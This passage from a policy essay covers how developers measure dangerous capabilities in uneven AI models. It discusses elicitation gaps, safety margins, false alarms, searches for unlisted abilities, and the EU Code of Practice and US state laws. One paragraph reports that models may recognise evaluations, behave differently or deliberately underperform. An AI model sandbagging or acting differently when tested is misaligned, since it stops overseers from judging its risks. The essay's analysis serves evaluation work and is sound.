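Because elicitation takes substantial resources, a developer may carefully study the gap between a model's measured score and its full ability in one domain, then apply the result to others. This can lead to serious errors when the model's abilities are uneven. Suppose the threshold for planning biology experiments is 70 and a model scores 55. The developer knows from long experience that better elicitation adds about 5 points in coding, so it estimates the model's full ability in biology at 60 and concludes that the model is below the threshold. If the gap in biology is really 20 points, the model's full ability is 75, which is above the threshold.

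The gap between a model's test score and what it can do probably varies by domain. Developers sell models as programming assistants, so they have already put much effort into the prompts and software for coding. There may be less room for improvement there than in laboratory planning, where they have less commercial reason to do the same work. Safety training can also teach a model to refuse questions about pathogens that it could answer, which lowers its score on those questions but not on coding. Extra attempts also help more in domains where a computer can check the answers.

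The significance of a gap also depends on where it falls on the scale. Suppose the 5-point coding gap came from a rise from 90% to 95%. That rise halves the failures and multiplies the odds of success by about 2.1, from 9:1 to 19:1. If elicitation multiplied the odds by the same factor in biology, a score of 55% would rise to about 72% instead of 60%, putting the model over the threshold. Odds may not be the right scale, but a developer who borrows a gap from another domain has to choose one, and in this example the choice determines whether the model crosses the threshold.

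Testing can also misrepresent a model's profile when it brings out more of the model's ability in one field than in another. If testing understates ability by 5 points in coding and 20 in biology, a model whose full ability is 75 in both will score 70 and 55 and look uneven. With the same gaps, a model whose full ability is 60 in coding and 75 in biology will score 55 in both, which hides its strength in biology. Some of the unevenness that researchers have measured in AI models may therefore come from how the models were tested.

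A developer that wants to know how much thorough elicitation improves on basic elicitation in a domain has to measure the difference in that domain, preferably on harmless tasks. For biology, it could compare the two on a project such as growing yeast, with the same tools and length of work that a dangerous project would need. The developer would still be extrapolating, because the model might refuse the dangerous version or handle it differently, but a harmless biology project is much more similar to a dangerous one than coding is.

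### When to stop

A tester can stop as soon as a model reaches the threshold, because more elicitation won't change the answer. Showing that a model is below the threshold takes much more work, because an untried method might still succeed.

Shrinking gains from better prompts predict only what more prompt-writing would achieve, so a tester who stops there may miss what other methods would add. Suppose the model that scored 55 gains 6 points from one round of better prompts, 3 from the next and 1.5 from a third, reaching 65.5. If each further round added half as much as the one before, all the remaining rounds would add 1.5 points in total, and the model would level off at 67, just below 70. Similarly, someone who tuned GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts for ARC-AGI-3 might have seen the gains level off at a low score and never tried letting it write programs.

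It would be safer to keep trying to bring out a capability until several quite different methods have stopped helping. Early researchers, for example, concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of a hidden object, because the dogs failed when an experimenter moved it inside a container. Voudouris and colleagues explain that the dogs had been following the container, and that several independent kinds of test now suggest dogs can keep track of hidden objects. Repeating the original test with more dogs would have made researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

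The right amount of effort also depends on who might use the model. If a model stays on a company's servers, outsiders can change the prompts and tools but can't fine-tune it unless the company lets them. If the company publishes the model or a thief copies it, people can fine-tune it and keep improving it for years. A developer can't hold off until those improvements appear, so at some point it has to stop testing and leave a safety margin for methods nobody has tried.

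All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well. Animals sometimes fail because they have lost interest, as Happy may have done with the paint. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or hold back deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this doesn't necessarily underperform, and the finding concerns tests of alignment rather than ability. But such awareness makes a low score harder to trust, and trying more prompts may not help if the model recognises those tests too.

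### Abilities nobody listed

Thorough elicitation in every listed domain can still miss an ability that isn't on the list. Animal researchers sometimes look for unexpected behavior by giving an animal an object and no task. In the 1970s, Parker gave primates a knotted nylon rope, a metal bar or both, and recorded everything they did with the objects. Cunningham reports that chimpanzees handled the rope in 40 different ways on average, compared with about 17 for gibbons and fewer than one for spider monkeys. In a later study of the same kind, chimpanzees floated a wooden cube in their drinking water and a macaque fed a rope in and out of the wire mesh as if sewing, behaviors that a pass-or-fail test would probably not have included.

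Even when a test has no right answer, its results depend on what the tester provides. Gibbons touched the metal bar 171 times and macaques 62 times, but macaques touched the rope 185 times and gibbons 96 times. With only one of these objects, Parker would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which animal was more curious.

AI testers could do something similar by giving a model a well-equipped, isolated computer and a very broad goal, then having specialists from different fields review its work. The specialists would look for skilled steps as well as finished results, since a model can do something remarkable in a project that fails. The testers would also need to vary the equipment, because they can't find out whether a model can use laboratory software without giving it access to some.

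Reports from everyday use can also suggest what a system can do. The competition tests followed stories from the wild, such as Jane Goodall's account of a chimpanzee that spotted fruit and avoided even looking at it until the others had left. Hare and colleagues treated such stories as a reason to design a better experiment, not as proof. Developers could likewise take users' surprising claims about a model and test the plausible ones under controlled conditions.

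No search can prove that it has found every ability, but testers could estimate how many they have missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search the same model independently. One finds 12 unlisted abilities and the other finds 10, with four in common. The second team found four of the first team's 12, so it probably found about a third of all the unlisted abilities. Since it found 10, there would be about 30 in total, of which the two teams have found 18 and missed 12. This estimate assumes that every ability is equally easy to find. Both teams would tend to find the obvious ones, so the overlap would be too large and the real number of missed abilities would probably be higher than 12.

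## Writing commitments for uneven systems

Better tests and wider searches help only if a developer has promised to act on the results, so the wording of the promise matters too. Four changes would make a safety framework fit uneven models better: acting on the highest result in any domain, adding a margin for imperfect elicitation, tracking a model's weakest abilities as well as its strongest, and searching regularly for abilities the framework doesn't list. Each already has some support in European rules or among researchers. All four have drawbacks, and testing more domains will produce more false alarms.

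### Act on the highest result

The simplest change is for a developer to act as soon as the result in any domain reaches that domain's threshold, whatever the average. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes much the same approach. A company that signs the Code agrees to judge each serious risk separately, then the overall risk, and to go ahead with a model only if all are acceptable.

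The Code's main exemption also doesn't depend on averages. A company can skip some requirements, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on any relevant benchmark, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. Suppose the old model scored 50 on each of five benchmarks, and the new one scores 60 on one and 20 on the other four. The average has fallen from 50 to 28, but a ten-point rise is unlikely to count as small, so the company would probably have to do the full assessment.

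The main drawback is the time it takes to test every domain properly. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and test methods. Four domains would take one team about 80 working days, or four teams working in parallel about a month. Each team also needs specialists in its subject, a large computing budget and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Small companies would find this hard, though the Code lets them write shorter reports and ask the EU's AI Office for help.

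Acting on a model's highest result doesn't cover every danger. Some harms require several skills, and a model with an even profile may be more likely than an uneven one to supply all of those skills on its own, even if none of its results is near a threshold. A framework therefore still needs a judgement of overall risk like the Code's.

### Add a margin for what the test missed

The second change is to add a margin to each domain's score to cover that domain's elicitation gap, then compare the total with the threshold. Signatories of the Code must use a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, improvements to the model after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. The Code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify a size. METR's example framework, written as a model for companies, also has a section on safety margins.

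A margin equal to the average gap would be too small about half the time. Suppose a developer has measured the gap on harmless biology projects and found an average of 12 points with a standard deviation of 5. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a margin of 12 + 1.64 × 5, or about 20 points, would cover 95% of them. With only a few projects, the developer couldn't be sure of the average or the standard deviation, so the margin should probably be larger.

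Margins make developers add safeguards to some models that don't need them, but they also reward better testing. If a team's extra work raises a model's score by 4 points and justifies cutting the margin from 20 points to 6, the score plus the margin falls by 10 points. A developer can get the same benefit by claiming without good evidence that its gap is small, so an outside reviewer should check how it measured the gap.

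Developers also shouldn't use a margin to excuse poor elicitation. Under the Code, testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, and give it tools and software like those its customers will use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with the reported practices of eight developers. These practices include flexible limits on how much text a model can use in hacking tests, and up to five attempts per question in some tests related to weapons. They are useful steps, but reporting them doesn't show how much ability the tests missed.

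### Two models with the same average

Two more invented models, with different scores from A and B, show how the first two changes work together. The threshold is 70 in every domain.

| Domain | Margin | Model A's score | A with margin | Model B's score | B with margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | 5 | 60 | 65 | 85 | **90** |
| AI research | 8 | 60 | 68 | 60 | 68 |
| Chemical weapons | 15 | 60 | **75** | 50 | 65 |
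| Biological weapons | 20 | 60 | **80** | 45 | 65 |
| **Average** | **12** | **60** | **72** | **60** | **72** |

With the margins included, both models average 72, two points above the threshold of 70. An alarm based on that average would go off for both, but it wouldn't show which domain to worry about or which safeguards to add. The separate totals for each domain would show this. A is over the threshold in chemical and biological weapons because of the margin added for tests that may have missed a lot. B scored 85 in cyberattack, which is over the threshold even without a margin.

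B needs safeguards for cyberattack now, without waiting for more elicitation. The developer should protect the model against theft, limit its hacking abilities to trusted users and watch for misuse. It doesn't need the same restrictions on chemistry or biology, where B is below the threshold even with large margins.

A needs temporary restrictions in chemistry and biology, along with more elicitation in both. If further elicitation raised A's biology score to 64 and reduced the remaining margin to 4, the total would be 68 and the developer could lift the biology restrictions. If the score rose to 72, they should stay. Until that work is done, the developer could offer A through its own servers with filters on dangerous questions, but it shouldn't publish the model for download, since it couldn't recall the copies.

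A's result is more than a technicality. Suppose the true gap is equally likely to be any value between zero and the full margin. A reaches 70 if the gap is at least 10 points, and the chance of that is one in three in chemistry and one in two in biology. If the gaps are independent, the chance that A is over at least one threshold is 1 − (2/3 × 1/2), or two in three.

OpenAI's Astra went from a position like A's to one like B's in two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence on August 18, and OpenAI announced its finding on September 1.

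A framework should respond differently to uncertainty about a capability than to measured strength, so that developers have a reason to test well. If uncertainty led to the same permanent restrictions as measured strength, a developer would gain nothing from better testing. But a developer could avoid safeguards by testing badly if uncertainty had no consequences.

### Track the floor as well as the spikes

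The third change, proposed by Morris and colleagues, is for developers to track a model's general floor as well as its spikes. They expect a rising floor to make dangerous spikes more likely, because specialised abilities develop more easily in a model that is already competent at most things. A model that can plan, remember and use tools may need only a little extra training to become good at hacking, while a model that can't would need much more.

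This claim is plausible but untested. The strong correlations between benchmarks give it some support, since models that are better at most things tend to be better at each particular thing. But the toy model that mastered the 15-puzzle had no general competence to build on, so a spike can also come from the right training data alone. Researchers could test the claim on harmless abilities by checking whether models with higher floors develop more spikes in their next versions.

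Whether or not the claim is right, a high floor is also a sign that a model might reach several thresholds at once. Suppose the next versions of A, whose floor is 60, and B, whose floor is 45, each gain 10 points in every domain. B's scores become 95, 70, 60 and 55, so it reaches one more threshold. A's scores all become 70, so it goes from reaching no thresholds on its measured scores to reaching four. Its developer would suddenly need four sets of safeguards, and the model would have all the skills for a project that combined them.

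Measuring the floor takes fairly little extra work, because developers already run most of the general benchmarks. The greater risk is that they misuse the result. Morris and colleagues think a model with a very low floor is unlikely to have much impact even if it has some strong abilities, because it would lack the minimum memory or planning it needs. That may be right for a model working alone, but it is much less reassuring when a person can do the planning. Morris and colleagues also warn that anyone who tracks only the floor could be surprised by a spike. Developers therefore have good reason to test more often as the floor rises, but they shouldn't skip testing because it is low.

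Developers also need to track spikes over time, because they may have little time to prepare when a domain is improving quickly. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. If A's cyberattack total of 65 were rising by 2 points a month, its developer would have two and a half months before the total reached 70. That might be long enough to improve security, but not to repair weaknesses in a country's power grid.

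### Search outside the list

The fourth change is to search regularly for dangerous abilities that no threshold covers. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider others, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure and harm to public mental health. Their tests must include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour.

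The Code ties this open-ended testing to risks that the company has already identified. A team could therefore explore a model's hacking and biology abilities in great depth without looking anywhere else. The November 2025 version of METR's example framework, which marks the parts that come from the Code, likewise includes open-ended testing in its evaluation standards. The framework also has a separate section on exploratory research, which covers *open-ended red-teaming* (attacking a model without a fixed script) and how to use the findings.

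A search like this has no natural end, so a developer could promise a fixed amount of effort, such as two independent teams working for a month before each major release. Outsiders could then check whether it had kept the promise.

The developer also needs a rule for what to do with a discovery. It might promise to set a threshold for the new ability within 30 days, or explain publicly why the ability doesn't need one. Without such a rule, the people who want to release the model would decide how serious the discovery was. Some discoveries would be dangerous to publish, so the developer should be able to give the details to the government alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings.

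### Twenty chances of a false alarm

If any one domain can set off an alarm, a longer list of domains means more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests a harmless model in 20 domains, and each test independently has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With four domains it would be about 19%. A developer that halted work after every alarm would often halt work on harmless models, and its staff might soon stop taking alarms seriously.

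The developer could make each test harder to set off, but bringing the overall chance of a false alarm back down to 5% would mean cutting each test's false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.26%. This would be bad for safety because each test would miss many more dangerous models. Suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous models both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and dangerous models score 2.5 standard deviations higher on average. The test catches about 80% of dangerous models at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only about 38% at 0.26%.

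An alarm should usually lead to a closer look before a halt. Twenty tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, produce one false alarm per harmless model on average, so this would add about one investigation per release. If a second test in each domain also had a 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the chance that a harmless model would set off both tests in any of the 20 domains would be about 5%.

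The second test also adds another chance of missing a dangerous model. If each test independently catches 90% of dangerous models, only 81% are caught by both. So the second test should be much more thorough than the first, and the developer should keep temporary restrictions in place until the second test is finished. A measured strength like B's is different, because the score is far enough above the threshold that it is unlikely to be a fluke.

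The 64% figure is also too high for real tests, because domains overlap. If all 20 tests always gave false alarms about the same models, the overall chance would be 5%. The true figure is probably between 5% and 64%.

A company can also treat its new models as if they had already crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that OpenAI was making this assumption about its new models while strengthening their defensive cybersecurity skills. Under this policy, it matters much less if a test wrongly flags a model as dangerous, because the safeguards are already in place. But every user has to put up with those safeguards, even when the model is harmless.

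### Discretion and the appeal of one number

More measures can also give a developer more room to choose the answer it wants. With 20 test results, 20 margins and a panel of experts, it can nearly always find something reassuring to cite. Current frameworks already leave developers a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development.

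Extra measures give a developer more discretion if it weighs all the evidence together, because each new test may produce a result that it can use to outweigh a bad one. If any single result can require action, a new test can only add reasons to act, and the developer's discretion is limited to setting the thresholds and margins. For example, A's total for chemical weapons is 75, but cutting the margin from 15 to 9 would lower it to 69, below the threshold for action.

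Developers should therefore set both numbers before they see the results, and explain any later change. Even a precise threshold gives little protection if a company can drop it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the company left out of the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in hacking tests.

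The Code has several checks on this sort of discretion. A signatory must record what it changed in its framework and why. Its reports to the AI Office must include all relevant test results, how it elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These reports make it harder to hide an inconvenient result, but they go only to the regulator, so the public can't use them to check the company's decisions.

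A single public number still has an advantage, because rivals and regulators can see at once whether a company has crossed the threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an article from December 2026, summarises OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, whereas shared rules would let each company know what the others had to do. OpenAI published its loss figures partly to help establish a common measure.

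A rule that is easy to enforce can still miss the danger. Kaplan's case for tracking several measures applies here, since a single number may not capture all of a developer's progress. Compute has the same weakness as a measure. In a statement published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Act's single compute threshold might soon stop serving its purpose.

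It seems best to use one number to decide which models the rules cover and when tests are due, and to use domain results to decide which safeguards each model needs. Enforcing the domain rules would take more work than checking one number. But if the developer has fixed its thresholds and margins in advance, a regulator only has to check whether the tests were sound and whether each domain's total is above or below the cutoff.

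### What the rules require now

The EU's Code comes closest to the four changes of any rules now in force. It covers risks one by one, requires a margin for under-elicitation, calls for forecasts and includes a search for other risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a company must repeat the process of assessing and reducing risk until every identified risk is acceptable. The company has to complete the full process only at certain points, above all before it puts a model on the market, with lighter tests in between.

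The Code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025 and have been enforceable since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company that signs gets some legal benefit, but under the Code's terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

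California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage all four changes, because it is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise of a 20-point margin in biology than a promise of "appropriate" testing.

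New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar design. In November 2026, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* that it will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Fast reporting helps others learn from an ability that has already caused trouble, but developers still need to look for such abilities before release.

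OpenAI has begun to add commitments that apply earlier than the law usually requires. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, full, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

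Safety cases could suit uneven models well, because developers have to state their assumptions. A developer would have to argue, for example, that a score of 45 in biology and a margin of 20 show that B is below the threshold. But the format alone doesn't prevent a developer from making the mistake of relying on a low overall score. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework for them.

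Companies' commitments are weakest on risks they haven't thought of. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored between 0% and 10% for promising to identify new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding them. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, but still no more than 10% on identifying new risks.

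These scores cover only what companies committed to in their frameworks, and they predate the policy Anthropic published in February 2026. Companies may do more in practice. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming as early as 2022, and both it and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography though no threshold required them to look. But a company that searches voluntarily can cut the search short when a release is running late.
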